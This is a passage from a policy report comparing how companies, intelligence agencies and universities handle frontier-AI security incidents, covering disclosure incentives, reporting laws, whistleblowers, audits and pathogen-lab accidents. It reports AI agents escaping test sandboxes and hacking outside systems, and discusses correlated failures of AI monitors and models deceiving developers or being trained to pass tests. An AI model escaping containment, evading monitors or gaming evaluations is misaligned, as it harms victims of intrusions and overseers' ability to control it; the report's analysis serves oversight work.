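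Most of the sources are anonymous and the brothers do not attribute most of the lapses to particular companies, so outsiders cannot check these allegations and the companies cannot answer them. People who agree to such interviews are also likely to be unusually worried. The brothers themselves are advocates, and their report sets out how the US government could run a secure project to build superintelligence, a case that depends on private companies being insecure. The State Department, which had coordinated with them on their earlier work, said that work was only one of many sources and did not represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously.

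The reports of small lapses deserve more trust than the claim that states regularly steal model weights. Any employee can see a colleague working in a café, and the exposed files and contractor accounts of 2026 are similar lapses, but few researchers would be in a position to know about regular theft by states. Harris and Harris also acknowledge that most of the laboratories have improved their security since the first interviews.

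According to The Washington Times, a source close to a 2023 meeting between members of Congress and Google DeepMind said the company seemed more focused on research security than academics were. Such comparisons with universities are rare, and this one is one person's impression, but it fits what companies and universities each reward.

### Overclassification and obedience in agencies

Officials can lose their careers for classifying too little but rarely suffer for classifying too much. As a result, they overclassify, marking information as secret when its release would do no harm. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification was excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified. Those figures were impressions, but auditors have since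 measured part of the problem. In 2006 the government's Information Security Oversight Office sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from open shelves at the National Archives and judged that 24 per cent clearly did not qualify for withdrawal and another 12 per cent were doubtful.

Too much secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because careless people stop respecting the label. An agency that marked every document about a model as Top Secret would give its staff no sign that the training recipe matters more than the team's canteen rota. Vague categories for unclassified information have a similar effect. Hamre criticised a draft Pentagon rule on "sensitive" unclassified computers because it did not define "sensitive", so any local official could have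 applied the word to almost anything.

Strict rules can also replace judgement. In 2014 the Air Force suspended about 90 nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana over cheating on monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders treated anything below 100 as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions. Many of the officers could have passed honestly, but commanders had made a perfect record more valuable to them than an accurate one, much as zero tolerance had at Los Alamos.

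Deference to rank is dangerous when a junior person holds the crucial fact. In February 2001 the nuclear submarine USS Greeneville, running late on a cruise for civilian guests, surfaced at speed under a Japanese training ship near Hawaii and killed nine people. A sailor had calculated that a ship was close and approaching, but he did not tell the captain, who had just looked through the periscope and seen nothing. At an AI host, a young analyst might similarly notice an agent behaving oddly but stay silent after a senior officer has declared the system safe. Commercial engineers generally argue with their managers more freely, although the OpenAI emails show that managers can still overrule their objections.

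### Can disciplined organisations avoid accidents?

In the 1980s Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found leaders who put safety ahead of output, overlapping checks, constant practice, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. In one case, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it, and the next day they commended him, whereas the emergency team at Los Alamos had no reason to expect similar treatment.

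The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can also interact in unforeseen ways.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, since the military had money and strict discipline and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Yet he found many near misses, some of them triggered by safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to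 other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also found that the military learned badly from such events. Officers had careers and units to protect, so some reports were misleading, and secrecy kept outsiders from correcting them. Strong discipline can make this worse, because people who are very loyal to a unit may hide its mistakes.

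The Berkeley researchers replied that they had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never promised perfection. Their supporters can also cite the decades without an accidental nuclear detonation, but that record is weak evidence, because even with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, there would be a 61 per cent chance of fifty years without one (0.99⁵⁰).

The theories disagree most clearly about redundancy. Suppose each of two monitors misses one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action one time in 10,000. If a shared weakness also causes both to miss one in 500, that rate rises to about one in 480, and the second monitor adds much less protection than its designers expected. Two AI monitors that both treat a model's written reasoning as accurate could easily share such a weakness.

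| At an AI host | Prediction from the Berkeley research | Prediction from Sagan's study |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second monitor | It catches most of what the first one misses | Shared flaws and overconfidence cancel much of the gain |
| Military-style discipline | Fewer lapses, provided that junior staff can stop work | Fewer small lapses, but more concealment |
| A minor model incident | Staff report it and the host improves | Managers protect themselves and the host learns little |
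| The best way to reduce accidents | Build a culture that rewards caution | Run fewer dangerous models, with fewer connections between them |

OpenAI's intrusion does not count against the Berkeley researchers' theory, because OpenAI lacked several of the conditions they consider necessary, such as leaders willing to delay work for safety. The intrusion still seems to offer some support for Sagan, since the agents combined their efforts in ways that staff had not foreseen. The British AI Security Institute came closer to meeting these researchers' conditions, and it stopped its tests promptly once it noticed trouble.

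AI is a hard case for the optimists because the models change every few months, whereas a carrier crew practises the same landing thousands of times with aircraft that stay in service for decades. An intelligence agency's discipline would therefore help more with the stable parts of containment, such as guarding a vault, than with supervising AI agents. Sagan's findings about secrecy are especially worrying for agencies, but they increasingly apply to companies too, as companies keep their strongest models for internal use.

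Some measures make sense on either view. For example, a host could let even the most junior person on call stop a test without asking anyone, but require a senior signature to restart it.

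## Legal duties and incentives to report incidents

Even when staff report an incident to their managers, outsiders may never hear about it. The host can tell those harmed, an overseer such as a regulator or a congressional committee, or the public, and it may tell one without telling the others. A company that an AI agent has hacked needs to know quickly so that it can change its passwords. An overseer can check whether other hosts have the same weakness, and voters can judge whether the host should have such a model.

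### A simple model of disclosure

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that an incident comes out anyway, L the host's loss if it does, F the penalty for having hidden it, and D the cost of disclosing it. A host that considers only its own costs gains by disclosing when:

p × (L + F) > D

| Situation | p | L | F | Expected cost of hiding | D | Host's choice |
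|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 10 | Stay silent |
| Penalty for hiding | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 10 | Disclose |
| Same penalty, tighter secrecy | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 10 | Stay silent |

In the last situation, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to make the host disclose. The same fine can therefore be enough for one host but not another. An agency that classifies its work can keep p very low, and governments seldom fine their own agencies. At a company, p is higher because employees move to rivals, reporters cover the industry full time, and victims may notice the incident. It is probably higher still at a university, where people come and go and little is secret.

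The cost of disclosing an incident depends on who is told. If a confidential report to a regulator costs the host in the last row 5 instead of 10, it will make one, because hiding the incident costs it 6. This is a good argument for keeping some reports confidential, but victims and other hosts may then learn nothing from them.

The formula doesn't account for incidents the host hasn't noticed. A host cannot disclose these, and a penalty for hiding incidents gives it a reason not to look for them. The formula also treats the host as a single decision-maker, but the manager who decides whether to report may lose their job over an incident that would barely affect the institution.

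### What companies have to report

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
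| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which normally means more than 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the code; to the European AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities rules | Companies with shares on US markets | Four business days after the company judges a cyber incident material; in a public filing | Varies by case |

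Both state laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The main weakness of the state laws is how much harm most types of incident must cause before a company has to report them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

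A spy could therefore copy the complete weights of a frontier model, and the company would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California. If the thief's government later used the model to hurt someone, the company might be unable to link the injury to the theft. SB 53 does require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model, but they describe risks the company expects rather than incidents that have happened.

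The Hugging Face intrusion exposed this gap within seven months of the law taking effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The agents arguably subverted OpenAI's controls by breaking out of their sandbox, but under the law this counts only if they also deceived the developer.

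According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also connects the request to the intrusion. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger. It also had a commercial reason, because it had already faced the consequences of disclosure and a stricter law would make its rivals face them too.

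The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definitions as California but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The period starts as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. The original Act had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

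A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 per cent, whereas the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Smaller developers in California have the same duty to report, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the state laws on theft of weights. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one where someone takes the weights or a model copies itself out of the company's systems, even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. The AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents binds Meta too, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. However, the Act does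 not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover unreleased research models such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

Securities rules are meant to serve investors, so whether a company must report an incident depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft of model weights could easily meet that test. An incident in which a model damages somebody else's computers might not, unless the developer faces a large lawsuit or loses customers. The US attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. The rules apply to listed companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, and would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI only once they listed their shares. Penalties have been modest. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined four technology companies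 between $990,000 and $4 million each for misleading investors about how badly the SolarWinds hackers had affected them.

People harmed by an incident have the clearest legal right to be told about it when it involves their personal data. When a company leaks records such as social security numbers, all fifty US states require it to notify the affected residents, but no comparable law requires it to warn the likely victims of a stolen model.

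Companies have also made voluntary arrangements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described several in July 2025. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second-lowest standard provides, and Google DeepMind said it "aims to share" information about models that pose unmitigated material risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to their models and worrying new capabilities. This agreement could spread a warning faster than any regulator could, but outsiders cannot tell how often the companies have used it.

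### Duties that follow the developer instead of the host

The state laws place the duty to report on whoever trained the model, who may not be the host. A company that supplied a model to a defence agency would have to report a critical safety incident there, but might not know that one had occurred. For example, Anthropic did not monitor the use of its Claude Gov models. The agency would know about the incident, but these laws would not require it to report because it did not train the model.

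Both states also avoid regulating the federal government. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A secrecy clause in a classified contract could therefore override California's duty to report.

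Most universities are also free of these duties. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. California's law has no such exemption, so a research university with billions of dollars in revenue could count as a large developer. But hardly any universities could afford to train a model above the threshold, and one that only held a copy of another developer's model would have no duty under the law.

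### What agencies have to report

US agencies report mainly to overseers who keep the information secret. The National Security Act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. It sets no fixed deadline and no fine for failing to comply. For cyberattacks, however, federal information-security law gives agencies seven days to tell Congress about a major incident.

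Anyone who learns that classified information may have leaked must immediately report it to a responsible official. That official's agency must then investigate and notify the agency that classified the information. The investigating agency must also report certain violations, such as those that involve large amounts of material or reveal a systemic weakness, to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

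An agency has stricter duties to report stolen weights than a company has under SB 53. If the agency had classified the weights, staff would have to report a suspected theft to their superiors immediately, whether or not anyone had been hurt. But these rules are poorly suited to incidents caused by a model's own behavior. An AI agent might read thousands of files that its task did not require while everything stayed on the classified network. Staff could reasonably conclude that nothing had leaked and that they had nothing to report.

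Each large agency also has an inspector general, who audits and investigates it from inside. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year. When one finds an especially serious problem, the head of the agency has seven days to pass the finding on to Congress. Inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs, not on the agency's managers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

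The rules themselves can also be secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot see what companies must tell the testers about earlier incidents, or what officials do when a test goes badly. The risk that developers could train their models to pass is a reason to hide the test questions, but it doesn't justify hiding who has to report what to whom.

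### What universities have to report

No general US law requires a university to report the theft of a model's weights or the escape of an AI agent from its sandbox. Its reporting duties come from its funders and data providers. Defence contracts that involve sensitive unclassified information usually require the university to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. Researchers who hold individual genetic data from the National Institutes of Health must report a breach within 24 hours. A university with classified contracts must report losses to the government, like any other contractor.

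A university could therefore have a strict deadline for reporting a leaked genetic database and none for reporting a dangerous model that a professor built with a private donation. The main penalty is the loss of current or future funding. This can deter a laboratory that depends on federal grants far more than a $1 million fine deters a large AI company, but it also discourages the laboratory from admitting to an incident.

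### How hosts have handled disclosure

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the FBI or the public, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the case in July 2024.

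OpenAI probably broke no reporting law, and even SB 53 would not have covered the case. But the executives' view of the hacker was the kind of judgement the FBI could have checked. The incident stayed secret for about fifteen months, although hundreds of employees knew about it. This is only one case, and incidents that never come out are missing from the record, but it suggests that a company's chance of exposure over a year or so can be quite low.

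OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government about an AI agent's June 2026 intrusion into the government's Medicare portal. The delay before OpenAI discovered the intrusion was a failure of monitoring, and only the delay after that counts as a decision to stay silent. Throughout both periods, the Australian agency could not check what the agent had opened or close the gap it had used.

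California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now testing whether older laws can punish this kind of conduct. He subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*. A group of 15 states made a similar demand for information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta sued on November 16 and asked the court for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices.

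California Attorney General Bonta relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which do not require 50 casualties. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. No court has ruled on these claims.

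Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that California alleges more than 80 escapes, whereas OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The two counts may cover different things, since an agent can leave its sandbox without harming anybody. But as long as each company decides what counts as an incident worth publishing, outsiders cannot compare companies' records.

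Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 are harder to explain by self-interest alone. The two victims it had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions, so the chance of exposure was presumably low. The company still told them, published its findings and later corrected them. It behaved better than OpenAI did in 2023. But Anthropic had less to lose by then, because OpenAI's announcement had prompted questions about every developer's tests, and the second company to disclose an incident tends to attract less attention than the first. A company preparing to sell shares also risks lawsuits if it omits important facts from its offering documents.

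Anthropic was less forthcoming about the outsiders who used its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. It gave what was probably its fuller account only in August, four months after the press reported the episode.

### The stolen NSA exploit behind WannaCry

The best-known government case involves EternalBlue, a hacking tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency warned Microsoft some time before March 14, 2017, when the company released a patch. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

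On May 12 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked users out of their files and demanded payment, disrupting at least a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack but has never officially confirmed that the NSA built EternalBlue.

The NSA's private warning did a lot of good, because anyone who installed the repair promptly was safe from this method of attack. A public warning before the repair was ready might have helped criminals find the flaw. Once the repair was ready, though, the secrecy became harmful, because hospitals that put off the update had no way of knowing that thieves held a tool for exploiting this flaw. If the NSA already knew in August 2016 that the thieves had EternalBlue, it also waited months to tell Microsoft.

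| Case | People harmed | Overseers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | OpenAI's staff and board heard by April 2023 | Executives did not tell the FBI | The press revealed it in July 2024 |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI told the agency after nearly three months | The Australian government apparently heard at the same time | Heard only after the agency did |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Two victims heard by late July | SB 53 probably required no report | Anthropic published its findings from July |
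| EternalBlue, 2017 | The NSA warned Microsoft but not the hospitals | Any notice to Congress was secret | The NSA has never confirmed it |

A host that lost a model's weights would be in a worse position than the NSA, because no software update can disable a stolen model. It could still warn maintainers of important software about the kinds of flaw the model is good at finding, but it would have to admit the theft to many outsiders, which an agency would find especially hard. The theft of the CIA's Vault 7 files became public only because WikiLeaks announced it.

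Government hosts can be open about incidents when secrecy isn't central to their work. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of misconduct by its AI agents that included the institute's own mistakes. It had no classified mission to protect and had good reason to show that it held itself to the standards it applies to companies.

### Whistleblowers

When a host decides not to report an incident, its staff may be the only people who can disclose it. They raise p in the formula, which may be why hosts try to control them.

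SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

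However, the protection applies only to "covered employees", the few people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Engineers are the most likely to notice that anyone can download the weights, but an engineer who did might not be covered. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal acts, and a company can be careless with its weights without breaking any law. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which makes it illegal to ignore a promise in the framework.

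SB 53 may have protected the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests, depending on their jobs, but it does not protect employees who go to the press. Companies can also discourage former staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back shares people had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them.

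Intelligence staff have a more formal route. An employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence was able to withhold it for weeks. The committees eventually got it because the inspector general told them it existed.

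Leaving that route is also much riskier. Losing a security clearance ends most intelligence careers, and anyone who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns about waste and surveillance through official channels and then spoke to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career. An analyst who saw an agency cover up a model incident would know of such cases.

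A tenured professor can publicly criticise their employer with less risk than almost anyone at a company or agency. Federal law also protects employees of organisations with government grants if they report a substantial danger to public health or safety connected with the grant. Doctoral students are in a weaker position because they may not count as employees, and they depend on one professor for references, funding and sometimes a visa. They are also the most likely to be running the model at night when something goes wrong.

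### What independent audits could add

Audits can reveal incidents without anyone having to risk their career by reporting them. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

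Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms of the audit. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including passages it has redacted from its public documents, but may forbid copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

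An audit need not be very thorough to change a company's decision. The silent host in the last row of the first table has a 10 per cent chance of exposure. If an auditor would also find one hidden incident in ten, independently of any leak, that chance rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The expected cost of hiding then rises from 6 to 11.4, which is enough to make the host disclose.

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with a law that defines reportable incidents as narrowly as California's does. If the auditor found that a spy had copied the weights without injuring anyone, the auditor could not fault the company for failing to report the theft. The auditor could still criticise the company's security, because its framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights.

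*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits of internal models, information security and how managers make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current audits. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For the next few years, then, audits will be better at catching carelessness than at catching a determined cover-up.

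Brundage and colleagues also want serious incidents to trigger a fresh review, and auditors to be free to widen their inquiries as problems emerge. That freedom would have been useful after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine a single week in July although the warning signs had begun in May. Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one next time, even if no single fee depends on the findings. They suggest a public-interest body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies.

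State officials also need the means to check what companies tell them. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and lets government verify the results. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify*, but argue that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only an auditor with access could tell whether OpenAI had done the assessments, since outsiders could see only that documents were missing.

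Agencies already have auditors in their inspectors general, who found gaps in the NSA's controls years after Snowden's theft. These offices would need staff who understand AI agents, and Congress could require them to examine any agency that hosts a highly capable model. Overseers with security clearances would see their reports, but the public often would not. At universities, audits of federal grants mostly examine how researchers spent the money. A funder could require a containment audit for any grant that involves a dangerous model, much as the government already sets conditions on work with dangerous pathogens.

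## The record of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Universities, companies, civilian agencies and armed forces have all kept anthrax and other dangerous pathogens for decades, and all have had accidents with them. In the United States, the same rules apply to all four, so differences in regulation explain less of the difference in their safety records. Institutions cannot be compared in this way for frontier AI, because companies hold nearly all the models.

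### One set of rules for every host

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm to people, animals or crops. Congress began regulating their transfer in 1996. After someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several journalists in 2001, a 2002 law extended the rules to every laboratory that possesses a select agent, as GAO explains. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

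Laboratories must register, accept inspections and immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes any exposure at work and any escape past the first layer of containment, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold for reporting stolen AI model weights.

Everyone with access to the pathogens must pass an FBI check of electronic records, which is much less thorough than a clearance investigation. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI's checks disqualified 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully and six had serious criminal convictions. Like other checks of verifiable facts, this one produces few false alarms but would miss a spy with a clean record.

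The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. The fourth column of the table shows the number of access approvals divided by the approximate number of institutions.

| Type of host | Share of institutions | Access approvals | Approvals per institution | Hosts with top-level (BSL-4) laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 36% | 3,517 | About 42 | 2 |
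| State and local government | 29% | 972 | About 15 | 0 |
| Companies | 17% | 1,221 | About 31 | 0 |
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | About 92 | 5 |
| Private non-profits | 5% | 752 | About 65 | 1 |

A typical federal institution gives more than twice as many people access to dangerous pathogens as a typical university does, so government control does not necessarily keep that number small. No company in the United States has a registered laboratory at the highest containment level, BSL-4, so the American record offers little evidence of how a company would handle the most dangerous pathogens.

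### Texas A&M's year of silence

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University cleaned a chamber in which colleagues had sprayed *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and can damage the heart and nervous system. She was an experienced microbiologist helping to operate the chamber, but she had no authorisation to work with *Brucella* and no training in its dangers. Government inspectors visited 13 days later and did not notice the exposure. The researcher had no symptoms yet, and the university had not told the inspectors about the spraying experiments. A state laboratory confirmed her infection on April 16, 66 days after the exposure.

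She told the university, which had to inform the CDC immediately but took a year to do so. The Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, found the case in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. Inspectors then found that the university had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that several workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the CDC suspended the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all its work with select agents in June. The university paid a $1 million fine in 2008, then the largest in the programme's history.

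GAO blamed poor training and a culture reluctant to be open about problems. The university also argued that a raised antibody level should count as an exposure only if the person fell ill, and it stopped reporting cases without symptoms. The CDC rejected this argument. AI companies currently have similar freedom to decide which of their models' actions count as incidents.

The watchdog could use the freedom of information law because Texas A&M is a public university. It could not have made the same request to a private company, and an intelligence agency could have refused it on grounds of secrecy. The university concealed an infection for a year, but its public status gave outsiders a good chance of finding out.

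### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

In the summer of 2019, a state-owned company in Lanzhou, China, was making brucellosis vaccine for livestock. From July 24 to August 20, its factory used expired disinfectant, so the exhaust air still contained live *Brucella*. The wind carried the bacteria to a nearby veterinary research institute, where staff and students began to test positive in late November. Officials identified the factory as the source about a month later.

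Officials in Lanzhou had confirmed 3,245 infections by September 2020 and more than 10,000 by the end of November, though they reported no deaths. The full count took months partly because tens of thousands of residents had to be tested. But the state also owned the factory, which gave officials a reason to play down the accident, so Lanzhou is an imperfect guide to how a private company would behave.

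### Live anthrax from the CDC and the US Army

In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples using a new method. GAO (2014) reports that a scientist inadvertently failed to sterilise the samples. Colleagues then handled the samples with few precautions in laboratories not equipped for live anthrax. On June 13 staff noticed bacteria growing on a test plate they had left in an incubator about a week longer than planned. The CDC announced the accident six days later. Dozens of employees took preventive antibiotics, and nobody fell ill.

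The CDC was slower to deal with a second accident that year. One of its influenza laboratories had sent the Department of Agriculture a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with a far deadlier strain. The department discovered the contamination in May and told the laboratory, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it for about six weeks. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* (2014) reports that the CDC halted its shipments of highly dangerous material on July 11. An agency that is willing to disclose accidents can still fail to do so because its staff have not told its leaders.

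The US Army made a similar mistake for much longer. Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples and reported it. The Pentagon made the problem public within a week. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade, and that more than half of the stored batches they tested still contained live spores. They also found that nearly 200 laboratories had received suspect material, though no illness came to light.

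Dugway had tested its batches after irradiation, but such a test uses only a small part of the batch. If, for example, 20 spores survive and the test takes 5 per cent of the liquid, the chance that the sample contains no live spore is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Tests of AI models have the same weakness. A behaviour that appears in one run in 10,000 will probably not appear in 1,000 test runs, but it will appear often if the host then deploys the model widely.

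Both sets of samples were dangerous mainly because the recipients believed the samples were dead and did not use the usual protection. Anthropic made much the same error with hacking tests that it believed were offline.

### The cover-up at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, did not witness the accident but later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

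The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

Sverdlovsk and Dugway were both military sites, but Moscow took 13 years to admit the Sverdlovsk accident, while the US government admitted the one at Dugway within days. The Soviet plant made an illegal weapon, so admitting the leak would have exposed the programme. Dugway sent its material to outside laboratories, which could test it and were legally required to report what they found. A military host's openness therefore seems to depend heavily on the purpose of the work and on whether outsiders can check it.

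### Pirbright's shared drains

Three organisations at Pirbright, in Surrey, England, worked with live foot-and-mouth virus: the government-funded Institute for Animal Health, the vaccine manufacturer Merial and a small company called Stabilitech. In August 2007 the disease appeared in cattle at a nearby farm, and by the end of September it had reached eight farms.

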